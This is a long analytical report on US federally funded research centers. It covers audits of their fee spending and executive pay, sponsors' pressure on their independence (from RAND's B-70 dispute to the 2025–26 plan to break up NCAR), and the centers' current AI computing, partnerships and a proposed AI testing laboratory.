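Audits were also uneven. According to GAO, auditors checked overhead costs at centers sponsored by the Defense Department, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission several years after the fiscal year ended. Several audits repeated earlier objections or raised significant ones that no one seemed to have resolved. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which did this work, blamed a staff shortage and said that other contractors' audits were also late. By 1995 it had reduced the backlog for the centers.

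The White House's procurement office agreed that agencies needed common guidance on fees, and asked the Energy Department's inspector general to examine the department's reasons for renewing its centers' contracts without competition. But it then put off the fee guidance until the Defense and Energy departments had revised their own rules. As of August 1996, GAO's 1969 recommendation had still not been carried out.

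### What the money went on

In 1994, the DoD Inspector General's *Contracting Practices for the Use and Operations of DOD-Sponsored Federally Funded Research* concluded that centers had spent $43 million of their $46.9 million in fiscal 1992 defense fees on things that fees should not cover. The same year, the Defense Contract Audit Agency reviewed MITRE's fee spending for fiscal 1993 and judged only 11 percent of it ordinary and necessary.

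Neither figure means that the rest was waste. Most of the $43 million paid for research that the inspector general thought belonged in overhead. The 11 percent depended on a standard that no one had defined, and some of the expenses that failed it were ones the government would ordinarily have reimbursed. The individual items give a better idea of the problem:

| Expense | Organization and fiscal year | Amount |
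|---|---|---|
| Interest on loans | MITRE, 1994 | $866,000 |
| Relocation allowances | MITRE, 1994 | $689,265 |
| Contributions | Aerospace, 1993 | $562,000 |
| Seeking new business, beyond what the Air Force reimbursed | Aerospace, 1993 | $521,500 |
| Conference meals and trustee expenses | Aerospace, 1993 | $143,100 |
| First-class airfare and similar travel | MITRE, 1994 | $79,181 |
| Personal use of company cars | Aerospace, 1993 | $58,700 |
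| Holiday party for executives | MITRE, 1994 | $33,177 |
| Security system for the president's home | MITRE, 1993 | $5,547 |

The most embarrassing expenses were among the smallest, though that doesn't make them easy to defend. Company cars, conference meals and trustee expenses at Aerospace together equaled about 1.3 percent of its $15.5 million Air Force fee. MITRE's 1993 holiday party cost about $110 for each of its 342 guests, and the company also paid $2,500 for a lunch and a tour of Washington for trustees' spouses. MITRE argued that commercial firms had similar costs and that it needed to spend this way to attract good people. That argument is fair for relocation allowances but much weaker for the spouses' tour.

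The largest item, $866,000 in interest, was partly the government's fault. The Army and the Air Force were slow to release money for work that MITRE had already started. The Army provided its first funds for fiscal 1994 two months into the year, and by January it had released only 16 percent of the estimated cost. Unbilled work reached $85.6 million that month, and MITRE borrowed to keep going. The body of GAO's report lists $47.6 million in loans, though its summary treats the $85.6 million as the amount borrowed. GAO estimated that prompt funding would have removed most or all of the need for a fee to cover interest.

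Aerospace increased its spending on seeking new business from $54,600 in fiscal 1990 to $1.4 million in 1994, hoping to keep skilled staff employed as its defense work shrank. The Air Force saw the benefit and reimbursed some of the expense. It also told Aerospace not to use its fee to cover spending above the agreed limit, but never put that in the contract. Aerospace said the extra money came from other sources, but the Air Force could not easily verify this because Aerospace pooled its funds.

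Pooling also made it hard to tell which customer was paying for what. The head of MITRE's air traffic division flew first class to a conference in London for $6,486. MITRE claimed the $2,471 coach fare as a cost and charged the other $4,015 to the pooled fee account, although the trip concerned work for foreign governments. Contracting officers had only occasionally checked whether the department was paying more than its share of such expenses. MITRE also tended to underestimate its fees from other customers, by $1.2 million in 1994, which made it appear to need more from the Army and the Air Force.

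GAO did not report any illegal spending. The Defense Department said in response to both of GAO's reports that neither the services nor the centers had acted improperly under the existing rules. This was almost impossible to dispute in Aerospace's case, because neither its sponsoring agreement nor its contract specified how it could use the fee. Air Force officials told GAO that Aerospace had an "inherent responsibility" to follow the plan it had presented, but the Air Force's only real remedy was to negotiate a lower fee the following year.

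More seriously, auditors concluded that MITRE had used its fee to pay costs it could have claimed for reimbursement, and so avoided the routine audit. Aerospace acknowledged paying some possibly reimbursable costs from corporate funds to avoid arguments with the Air Force or the auditors. Rules about reimbursement are much weaker if a center can move any questionable expense to an account that no one examines closely.

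### How much executives should earn

Pay adds much more to a center's cost than fees do. Aerospace's payroll in fiscal 1994 was about $208 million, more than 13 times its fee. The FAR allows a contractor to charge for salaries that are reasonable compared with those at similar firms, and federal pay scales do not generally apply.

In June 1992 Aerospace gave its executives special raises averaging 13 percent. It told the Air Force three weeks beforehand, which the Air Force considered too late for a proper review. Between September 1991 and September 1994, total executive salaries rose 78 percent, from $2.75 million to $4.91 million, according to GAO. Over the same period the number of other employees fell 17 percent.

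The 78 percent figure overstates the raises because the number of executives also grew, from 22 to 32. The average executive salary rose 23 percent, from about $125,000 to $153,300, and the ten extra positions account for about 70 percent of the added cost. Some of the new executives may have been promoted from within, in which case the net cost was smaller.

Aerospace said that its pay had fallen behind the industry's, that managers' pay was too close to that of the people they supervised, and that it had expected its budget to grow. The last reason is the least convincing, because Aerospace had already cut 423 jobs through layoffs and early retirement in 1990 and 1991.

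The Air Force asked the Defense Contract Audit Agency to check the salaries, and the auditors changed their conclusions three times. They first judged $4.7 million of Aerospace's pay over two years to be unreasonable. Aerospace pointed out that their comparison left out bonuses, which other firms paid their officers but Aerospace did not. The auditors accepted this and stopped questioning the officers' salaries. Their final figure for unreasonable pay was $2.1 million, all for technical staff and their managers. But they also challenged another $2.1 million, mostly officers' benefits, because Aerospace had not provided enough evidence to support it, so they still objected to $4.2 million in total.

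Later reviews show that whether the centers' pay was high depends on the comparison. The Pentagon's inspector general found that their chief executives earned about as much as those in private industry, but far more than the highest-paid civil servants. Other executives generally earned somewhat less than in industry, while scientists and engineers seemed to earn more than their counterparts at leading research organizations. If the centers overpaid anyone by industry standards, it was more likely their technical staff than the executives who attracted most of the attention.

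### The pay limits and the warning about talent

Congress had capped salaries at the centers for several years from 1969, and it set a new limit in the defense appropriations act for fiscal 1995. From July 1, 1995, a defense center could not use Defense Department money to pay anyone more than the top rate for senior federal officials, then $148,400. Sixteen Aerospace executives had salaries above that. A separate law froze pay for the year for people above the limit and barred them from receiving bonuses.

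The cap took effect only three months before the end of the fiscal year, and by August 1996 Congress had not extended it to fiscal 1996. It also covered only pay from defense appropriations, so a center with other income could in principle have used that income to pay the amount above the cap. Aerospace had earlier done much the same, using corporate funds for the part of its president's salary above a federal pay level.

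The Defense Science Board's 1995 task force warned that mandatory pay limits would lower the quality of the centers' staff. The Defense Department agreed after a consulting firm reviewed the pay of the people affected. The prediction is plausible for engineers whom aerospace companies also want to hire, but the cap did not last long enough to test it.

An Air Force experiment gives some evidence on the other side. In 1991 the command that bought its equipment proposed replacing 500 workers at centers and support contractors with civil servants, and expected to save $17.9 million a year. In a limited trial, 3,300 people applied for 167 jobs at one location. Officials reported that the new employees were performing well and that the Air Force was saving money. The Air Force did not expand the trial because the government was shrinking its workforce.

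The government could evidently fill some of these jobs at civil service pay. But the number of applicants is weak evidence that it could have recruited the most specialized engineers, and the officials were judging their own project. The defense industry was also shrinking in those years, so more engineers than usual may have been looking for work.

The Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 set today's main pay limit, which applies to contractors generally and caps how much of any employee's pay the government will reimburse. The limit started at $487,000 a year, about twice the 1995 cap after inflation, and rises with wages. It does not stop a center from paying more with other money. MITRE, Aerospace and RAND must report their top executives' pay in public tax returns, but those totals don't show how much the government reimbursed.

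### What changed afterward

Some changes came quickly. Congress restricted charitable contributions, and Aerospace agreed to stop using defense money for them. MITRE suspended its executives' party and began recording fee spending by division. Its contracting officers started using detailed quarterly reports. By January 1995 the Air Force had released about 85 percent of the year's estimated funding for MITRE. But MITRE planned to keep its officers' company cars and its relocation allowances.

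The Defense Department also wrote new guidance that required centers to detail the unreimbursed costs they wanted a fee to cover, and barred them from using fees to pay for costs that procurement law expressly disallowed. The comprehensive review now had to cover controls on fees. The department later barred contracting officers from using the weighted guidelines for centers at all. GAO counts all three of its recommendations as implemented, although on one the department considered issuing guidance on funding methods and decided against it. The military services kept some discretion over which costs a fee could cover.

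A fee based on need gives a center little reason to economize, because saving money this year may reduce its fee next year. NASA and the Energy Department therefore tied some fees to performance. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory could earn up to $12 million a year on top of a base fee of $6 million. But research performance is hard to measure. One goal in Argonne National Laboratory's contract was to pay 95 percent of suppliers' invoices on time, which is easy to check but does not measure the quality of the science. Two other Energy Department laboratories had contracts with performance measures that did not affect their fees.

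The fiscal 2026 appropriations act still generally bars defense centers from using fees to construct new buildings outside military bases, cover contract overruns or make certain charitable contributions. These restrictions address several of the old complaints without relying on a contracting officer to judge what is necessary.

It is less clear whether centers now spend their fees better. The Aerospace Corporation's accounts for fiscal 2020 include independent auditors' reports on its financial controls and its compliance with federal program rules, and it takes part in an audit program sponsored by the Defense Contract Audit Agency. That is more regular scrutiny than the Senate subcommittee found in 1992. GAO's reviews of the defense centers in 2019, 2020 and 2022 dealt with conflicts of interest, access to data and performance, so they don't show whether the faults of the 1990s have returned.

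## How independent can a center be of the agency that pays for it?

A sponsor defines its center's mission, approves its outside work, reviews its performance and decides whether it continues. The rules on competition and conflicts of interest keep commercial interests out of a center's advice, but they also add to the sponsor's power, because a center that can't bid for other work has few other sources of work if its sponsor is unhappy. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a center's standing as an honest broker depends at least as much on insulation from its customers as on insulation from industry.

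### The official argument

The usual argument for a center's independence, which the Defense Science Board made in 1995, is that private employees staff and manage the center and private trustees oversee it, so nobody there reports to the official whose program is under study. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FAR also treats a long relationship with the sponsor as a way to maintain a center's objectivity and independence. Presumably, staff who expect to still be there in ten years have less need to please the sponsor now.

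But a long relationship also makes a center more dependent on one customer, and the sponsor can reduce the flow of work at any time. The board claimed only that centers "attempt to minimize pressure to conform to the institutional positions of their sponsors". In the same report, it wanted centers to have "independence from interests that may conflict with sponsor interests", which is closer to loyalty to the sponsor than to independence from it.

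According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a successful center is committed to its sponsor's objectives but not always to the sponsor's policies. RAND, for example, could share the Air Force's aim of deterring a Soviet attack and still doubt that a particular bomber was the way to do it.

Sponsors have sometimes wanted this distance. The Air Force located RAND in California partly so that routine requests from Washington would not interrupt its research. When it needed a new study group in the late 1950s, RAND suggested using an existing Air Force office of about 200 analysts. The Air Force doubted that office's objectivity and performance, and ended up with the nonprofit ANSER instead. Since 1990, however, the FAR has called for centers to respond quickly to their sponsors, and a center that handles urgent requests every week starts to resemble the sponsor's own staff.

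### How the Army got rid of a director

The Army set up the Operations Research Office in 1948 to apply scientific analysis to military problems. It chose Johns Hopkins University to run it, partly to give the office some intellectual independence. The Army and the office never agreed on what the office was for. Many of its researchers wanted to study every aspect of warfare, while the Army mainly wanted help with logistics and supply.

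By 1961 the Army wanted to remove the office's director, Ellis Johnson, and Johns Hopkins refused. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the two then agreed to end the contract to force Johnson out. On September 1 a new nonprofit, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), took over the office's research program, staff, equipment and leases. One senior staff member joked that RAC stood for "Relax and Cooperate". Employees kept their salaries and conditions, and only some resigned.

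It is less clear that the Army was punishing the office for its advice. The Army historian Charles Shrader, quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Historians and the Early Era of U.S. Army Operations Research* (2019), gives several reasons: the Army's distrust of analysts, doubts about the timeliness and focus of their studies, the office's expanding interests and, "above all", Johnson's irascible personality. *Operations Research Office/RAC*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, adds trouble with the press. Johnson ran a summer program in which high school students worked on classified problems, such as the likely effects of an atomic attack on Washington. Their results leaked, and the *Washington Post* reported that "11 Boy Scientists" predicted 80 percent deaths.

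Any sponsor would object to such a leak, whatever the study concluded. None of these accounts identifies a finding that led the Army to act. The case is therefore good evidence that a sponsor can remove a leader it dislikes, but weaker evidence that it will do so because of unwelcome advice. Johns Hopkins could refuse an order to fire Johnson, but it could not make the Army keep the contract.

The new corporation had its own independent board of trustees, which formally gave it more autonomy than a university unit had. But according to INFORMS, the Army would not let it work on fundamental, long-range problems, which made it harder for the corporation to win substantial projects and pay its staff. The Army could limit a center's independence through the work it assigned, without changing the board.

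From about 1965 to 1972 the Army withdrew support from all three of its study centers, including the corporation, and in January 1973 it opened its own Concepts Analysis Agency to do much of their work. The Office of Technology Assessment takes this as a sign that the Army no longer cared whether its advisers were independent. That may be right, but the Army also found the centers slow and too academic, and budgets were falling, so the withdrawal looks more like a change of policy than a reprisal.

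### RAND and the B-70 bomber

The link between advice and money is clearer at RAND. RAND did not support the B-70, a supersonic bomber that the Air Force badly wanted. This particularly annoyed some Air Force officials, and RAND's 1961 budget initially fell by half, to $7 million. The Defense Department restored the money before the defense budget went to Congress.

The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the cut to RAND's position on the bomber, which makes this the historical case with the strongest evidence of retaliation. But there were other grievances. RAND's relations with the Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, had been troubled since the late 1950s, and RAND had been criticized in a 1952 Air Force study for avoiding evaluations of real weapons. RAND was reluctant to take part in any analysis that could lead to a contract for a particular firm, because it had left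 Douglas Aircraft to escape that kind of conflict of interest.

The cut did not last, but it began a long and difficult period between RAND and the Air Force. Even a threat that is never carried out can influence a center, because researchers who have nearly lost half their budget may avoid subjects the agency would dislike, and nobody can count the studies a center decided not to do.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who left RAND to found the Hudson Institute in 1961, thought RAND was becoming a captive of its client. He called RAND the "loyal opposition" and himself the "disloyal opposition". But Kahn had a rival institute to promote, and Hudson itself soon became a federally funded research center for a few years.

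The B-70 never entered service, so RAND was not alone in doubting it. If officials above the Air Force shared those doubts, they had a reason to protect RAND's budget. The Office of Technology Assessment doesn't identify who restored the money, so this is a guess.

### Control without a budget cut

A sponsor can also influence advice by taking part in the work. In 1956 the Defense Department created the Institute for Defense Analyses to support its Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which judged the military services' rival claims about their weapons. The same person was both the group's director of research and the head of the institute division that worked for the group. The group also assigned the studies, had a board review them, and arranged their publication. As a result, it was not obvious whether a finished report gave the institute's opinion or the government's.

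After a congressional investigation, the department and the institute abolished the double posts in late 1962 and kept the review board out of daily work. Many officers objected that the military would lose control over the studies, and a revised decision gave some of that control back. The institute's division still moved out of the Pentagon. The dispute was about who could shape a conclusion before it reached the secretary of defense, and a guaranteed budget would not have settled it.

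In 2013 the conservative Heritage Foundation, the liberal Center for American Progress and a technology policy group, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, jointly argued that the Energy Department was micromanaging its laboratories. They said hundreds of department officials based at the laboratories approved and rechecked decisions that managers and research teams should have made. Some critics want the department to choose the overall direction and leave the methods to the laboratories.

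The accidents and lost data at Los Alamos make it hard to argue for less supervision of safety and security. But an official can inspect a laser without having a say in what the scientists conclude. The critics' proposal would give laboratories more freedom in how they work, though it would do little to help a center that thinks its sponsor has chosen the wrong direction.

### When contrary advice was heard

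The Operations Research Office gave unwelcome advice for years before it closed. During the Korean War, Johnson's team studied whether to bring Black soldiers into all-white units. Its report overwhelmingly supported integration, and INFORMS considers the report a major step toward ending segregation in the Army. The office also persuaded the Air Force, which was not its sponsor, to use B-29 bombers for tactical bombing at night.

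In both cases an outside group changed what the military did, but neither case required the center to stand entirely alone. President Truman had already ordered equal treatment in the armed forces in 1948, so the integration study went against the Army's practice but supported the president's policy. The advice on night bombing was about tactics and did not threaten a program that a service's budget depended on.

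The record probably makes sponsors look less tolerant than they are, because a cut or a closure leaves documents and angry former employees, while a sponsor that quietly drops a bad idea after reading a draft leaves almost no evidence. Centers that soften their advice also leave little evidence, so it is impossible to say how often they do it.

### MITRE's losses in 2025

In April 2025 MITRE announced that it would lay off 442 employees in McLean, Virginia, after the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency canceled more than $28 million of MITRE's contracts. The canceled work was small next to the $2.4 billion that MITRE's six centers spent in fiscal 2024. The administration was canceling contracts across the government, with companies and universities as well as centers. There is no public evidence that it chose MITRE's contracts because of advice MITRE had given.

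The same month, MITRE nearly lost its contract to run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, a public list that gives each known software flaw its own number so that security teams can refer to the same one. On April 15, MITRE warned the program's board that the contract would expire the next day. The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which pays for the list, extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. The agency later blamed the near-lapse on contract administration rather than a lack of money.

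Retaliation is an unlikely explanation, because a numbered list of flaws contains little advice for a sponsor to resent. The episode is better evidence about continuity, since security teams around the world relied on the program, yet its future depended on whether one agency signed an extension in time. By contrast, the Pentagon's wider review of its research organizations in 2026 did not recommend closing any of them.

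### The plan to break up an atmospheric research center

The National Science Foundation founded the National Center for Atmospheric Research in 1960, and the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a consortium of 129 colleges and universities, has run it ever since. On December 16, 2025, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced on social media that the foundation would break up the center, which he called one of the country's largest sources of "climate alarmism".

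The operator had no warning. UCAR (2025) responded that day that it knew of the plan only from reports. The fullest account of what happened next is the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction*, which a judge issued in June 2026 after UCAR sued over one part of the plan, the transfer of the center's supercomputing facility in Wyoming:

| Date | What happened |
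|---|---|
| November 2025 | The White House budget office starts considering a breakup |
| December 17 | The foundation formally notifies the center and UCAR |
| January 23, 2026 | The foundation asks the public for ideas by March 13, and identifies no fault in UCAR's work |
| February 4 | A foundation official orders staff to pursue moving the supercomputing facility to the University of Wyoming |
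| February 12 | The foundation tells the center that it "has decided" on a transfer |
| March 11 | Asked for the reason, a foundation official replies: "Because NSF has said so" |

The foundation had therefore made its decision a month before the public's deadline to respond. It received about 2,500 responses and admitted in court that it had not yet duly considered them. It also argued that it had made no final decision, but the judge found that its letters and statements unambiguously showed it had.

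The motive for the breakup is disputed. Vought's remark suggests that the administration disliked the center's climate research, which would make the breakup a punishment for the center's findings. The judge also saw signs of retaliation against Colorado. At the time, President Trump was attacking the state's governor, Jared Polis, for refusing to release Tina Peters, a former county clerk in prison for crimes related to the 2020 election. A senior White House official publicly connected the breakup to Polis's unwillingness to work with Trump. According to Axios' *Judge blocks NCAR lab transfer* (2026), the judge wrote that other federal actions against Colorado the same week "considerably strengthened" the inference of retaliation.

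The budget office was already considering the breakup in November, before Trump attacked Polis on December 15, but the pressure on the governor had also been going on for months. The foundation described the plan as a restructuring. The court has not yet held a trial, so a preliminary injunction does not settle these questions. Still, the case differs from the cuts at MITRE because officials singled out one center, publicly criticized its work or its state's governor, and found no fault with its operator.

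On June 1 the judge stopped the transfer while the case continues. The order covers a major part of the breakup but not all of it (Zhang 2026, *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*). In August the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, filed its own suit to stop the closure, arguing that the administration lacks the authority to shut the center (Clark 2026, *Lawsuit challenges Trump effort to quash climate research*). The group called the move "politically motivated" (Kusnetz 2026, *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center*). UCAR was still managing the center on October 21 (Merket 2026, *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU*).

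Announcing the plan had already done some damage by the time the judge ruled. Over four months, UCAR lost eight employees who worked directly with the supercomputing systems, and four of them cited uncertainty about the organization's future. Three critical jobs in user support were still empty at the time of the ruling.

UCAR's protection came from the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law that lets courts overturn agency decisions made without adequate reasons. All of UCAR's claims relied on that act rather than on the special rules for federally funded centers. UCAR's agreements with the foundation were less helpful. They gave UCAR title to the supercomputing facility and authority to run it, but also allowed the foundation to order UCAR to hand over the title.

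### What a sponsoring agreement could protect

A sponsoring agreement could secure some protections against a sponsor, while others depend on Congress or on the operator's own charter:

| Protection | What the agreement could provide | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Steady funding | A minimum level of work, and notice before a large cut | An appropriation, or a separate line in the budget |
| Several sponsors | Joint sponsorship, with each agency's duties in writing | Protection from a president who directs all of them |
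| Research the center chooses itself | A fixed share of the budget | Protection if the whole budget falls |
| Publication | A deadline for the sponsor's review, limited to secret and proprietary material | Release of classified work |
| Assets | Clear ownership, with no right for the sponsor to order a transfer | Who gets the operator's assets if it dissolves |
| A fair ending | Written reasons and a completed review before any closure or transfer | A sponsor that still wants the center's advice |

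A separate budget line makes a cut visible. In 1976 the Pentagon's research office reported that MIT valued Lincoln Laboratory's line because both the military services and Congress could see it. But a visible line protects a center only if Congress is willing to object to a cut. Eos, a science news magazine, reported that in January 2026 the Senate passed a spending package by 85 votes to 14 without an amendment from Colorado's two senators that would have safeguarded the atmospheric center's funding. The 1984 policy letter promises steady support only as far as that is consistent with the agency's need for the center.

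Having several sponsors both helped and hurt RAND. Its studies for the secretary of defense's office made it less dependent on the Air Force, but they also led the Air Force to feel that RAND had compromised a relationship like that of a lawyer and client. Having more customers gives a center little protection when the pressure comes from the White House. The Air Force, the Navy and the federal weather agency all use the atmospheric center's modeling, but the budget office still planned to break up the center. Philanthropic money comes from outside the government, but it brings the conflicts already seen at RAND.

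The best precedent for protecting a center's choice of subjects is the Navy's 1967 contract with the University of Rochester to run the Center for Naval Analyses. Rochester agreed to take over only if the center could spend 23 percent of its budget on research it initiated itself and another 5 percent went to university research of possible use to the Navy. The contract also provided for wider distribution of the center's studies and gave its director more visibility among the Navy's leaders. Rochester could ask for these terms because the Navy was unhappy with the previous operator and wanted a university. An operator negotiating a routine renewal would have much less leverage.

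Outsiders can judge such terms only if they can read them. In March 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Amid Federal Moves to Dismantle Premier Atmospheric Research Center* announced that the group had asked the foundation to release the atmospheric center's management agreement. A requirement to publish sponsoring agreements, apart from any secret sections, would impose little burden.

Assets matter because an organization with its own money and buildings has time to find other work if a sponsor leaves. If RAND dissolved, its original funder, the Ford Foundation, would decide where its assets went, while Aerospace's charter left that decision to the Air Force. Aerospace did not fully control even its own property. In the 1970s, it waited two years for Congress to approve one building because of the law that followed the Hardy investigation.

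RAND's arrangement is easier to defend for private money than for federal money, because the government has a fair claim to assets that taxpayers paid for. It has one advantage over the protections in a sponsoring agreement, which is that RAND's charter does not depend on the Air Force's signature. A sponsoring agreement expires within five years, and the sponsor can refuse to renew its protections.

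## What AI work do the centers do now, and who has proposed a center for frontier AI?

Several centers run AI supercomputers and build AI tools for their sponsors, but none has published a model close to the frontier. The centers get their most capable models from private developers, which remain ordinary companies while acting as suppliers or partners. The most detailed proposal for a new AI center is for one that would test models. Few proposals concern building frontier systems, and the best known of those use the Manhattan Project as their example.

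### What the centers do with AI

MITRE runs a supercomputer in Ashburn, Virginia, where federal agencies can experiment with AI and build prototypes. According to MITRE (2026), this Federal AI Sandbox opened in late 2024 and is available to every agency that sponsors MITRE's work. Agencies can use it to train and evaluate foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can be adapted to particular tasks. The first projects included weather modeling, simpler systems for paying benefits, and image analysis. The machine may hold sensitive data up to the "controlled unclassified" category. MITRE's *Federal AI Sandbox* also lists military command and control and fraud detection as uses. Both pages are promotional and don't report results.

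MIT Lincoln Laboratory uses its newest machine, TX-GAIN, mostly for research outside language models. The laboratory's *Lincoln Laboratory unveils most powerful AI supercomputer* describes teams that evaluate radar signatures, fill gaps in weather data, look for anomalies in network traffic, and model how proteins interact for biological defense. Researchers on MIT's campus also use TX-GAIN.

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon works on how to build AI systems and keep them secure. In 2023 it set up a team to respond to security flaws in AI, extending its older work on ordinary software. According to *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a proposal from the nonprofit Federation of American Scientists, the institute has deep expertise in AI development but concentrates on defense uses and does not comprehensively evaluate frontier models.

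The Energy Department leads a much larger effort, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. All but one of the department's 17 national laboratories are FFRDCs. By October 2026 the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Idaho National Laboratory leads 32 partners in applying AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants. Brookhaven leads a project to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in a day. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects between them, on subjects such as fusion and critical minerals, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026).

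These projects mostly apply AI to science, but specialists from all 17 laboratories are also building a shared library of models and AI agents. A Department of Energy fact sheet describes this work as a joint design effort with US industry.

### How much computing they have

| Center | System | Processors | Published peak speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE's centers | Federal AI Sandbox | 248 Nvidia H100s | 1 exaflop | Running since late 2024 |
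| Lincoln Laboratory | TX-GAIN | More than 600 Nvidia GPUs | 2 exaflops | Running |
| Argonne National Laboratory | Equinox | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwells | 2,200 exaflops together with Solstice | Due in 2026 |
| Argonne National Laboratory | Solstice | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwells | See Equinox | Planned |

An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. The speeds in the table aren't directly comparable. MITRE's figure works out to about 4 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) per processor and Argonne's to 20. Argonne's newer chips explain part of that difference, but its figure is probably also based on less precise arithmetic. The number of processors is a better guide, and Argonne's Solstice would have about 400 times as many as MITRE's machine.

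The systems at MITRE and Lincoln are big enough to train specialized models and run experiments on existing ones, but no published account describes either organization training a model near the frontier. Solstice could allow the Energy Department to do so. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* calls Solstice the largest AI supercomputer planned for its laboratories, and DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* reports that researchers are to use the two Argonne machines to train "new frontier models" for open science.

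Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, found the plans for Solstice much vaguer than the announcement. He could not tell who was paying for it, where it would be located or exactly what research it was for. In its November 2026 fact sheet, the department named a different machine, Lux at Oak Ridge, as the first AI supercomputer that the mission had deployed.

In July 2026 the department announced Genesis-Science-1, its first model for general scientific use. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone will be able to download and run it. A private company, Arcee, leads the development, with help from the laboratories. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) says the company has secured the computing power and will handle all the training. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) says scientists at the laboratories will supply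 reviewed material. Argonne hosts the website where universities, companies and other laboratories can offer data, practice tasks and tests, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

This reverses the usual flow of technology from research laboratories to private firms. With Genesis-Science-1, a private firm builds the technology, and the laboratories contribute data and judge whether it is useful for science.

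### How frontier developers work with the laboratories

Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear information. *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (Axios, May 2026) reported that Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, would be the model provider at the national laboratories.

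Companies also give the laboratories tools and computing. In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia pledged $1 billion, the chipmaker AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed. The total is hard to compare with a budget because it depends partly on what the companies charge for their own products. The department also required large teams applying for its $293 million in research funding to include a private partner. Companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 team awards.

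None of these arrangements turns a developer into a center. The company has no sponsoring agreement and no five-year review, and it can sell the same model to anyone else. The government can also drop a company more easily than it can drop a center. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September 2026 the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks. By contrast, a sponsor that wanted to phase out a center would first have to offer it to the other agencies that use it.

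Developers want the laboratories' decades of scientific data, much of it unstructured, and their ability to create new data by simulating nuclear reactions, aging materials and other processes that few outsiders can study. Jacob Wentz of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* that developers are running short of good training data, so this data may be worth more to them than the contract.

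Wentz's main concern is security. The laboratories keep their classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but much of the surrounding research runs on more open ones. A spy who broke in to steal a company's model might also find information related to nuclear weapons. Even if the spy wanted only the model, the government could mistake the theft for reconnaissance of its nuclear systems and respond much more forcefully. Wentz also expects attackers to target the partner with the weakest defenses. He doesn't cite a breach caused by one of these partnerships, but the argument is plausible, and it would apply to a new AI center that shared data with several developers. He would keep the most sensitive data inside the laboratories and wants the government to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, so that it shares more threat intelligence with them.

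The other complaint is about money. Some reports say that the office of Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the Genesis Mission, is diverting research funds to it. Gil disputed those reports in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

### A center to test models

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new FFRDC called the National AI Laboratory. It would develop ways to measure what models can do, look for security flaws in American and foreign models, help write international standards, and advise on which models and chips need export controls. Its researchers would mostly experiment on models that others had trained and would sometimes train small ones, but they would not build frontier systems.

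The proposal describes two versions of the center. A prototype with dozens of staff would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, about as much as the cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for the Commerce Department. The full version would be closer in size to the Software Engineering Institute, which FAS says has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

FAS prefers a center to an agency mainly because of hiring. According to the proposal, AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap for most government workers, and pay senior researchers at least five times the cap. Commerce already has a small testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it must follow federal hiring rules. FAS acknowledges that companies and universities study some of the same questions, but thinks the government needs its own experts who work in the public interest.

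The budget does not really support the argument about pay. If the center were the size of the Software Engineering Institute, it would have about $186,000 a year per employee to cover salaries, computing, offices and support staff. Federal rules would let it pay its best people much more than a civil servant earns, but it could afford to do so for only a few. FAS's better argument is that some researchers would accept lower pay for the freedom to publish and to choose important problems. FAS notes that many senior people in industry have been looking for university jobs, which pay drastically less.

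Some researchers also own shares in AI companies, which FAS counts as an obstacle to hiring them into government. A center would face the same obstacle, because the FAR requires it to be free from conflicts of interest and its main job would be to judge those companies' products.

To found the center, Commerce would have to show that existing sources could not meet the need effectively. FAS argues that the current centers have other missions: the Software Engineering Institute works for defense, MITRE's cybersecurity center works on security, and Los Alamos and Berkeley use AI for science. That is a reasonable reading of their missions, but Commerce could instead consider expanding the cybersecurity center it already has. If the expansion changed that center's basic mission, Commerce would still have to go through the founding steps.

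Commerce would also need enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work. FAS proposes giving that job to CAISI, which it says cannot hire enough experts. This could still work, because checking research takes fewer people than doing it. But if CAISI had too few experts even for that, Commerce would have to rely on the center's own account of its performance.

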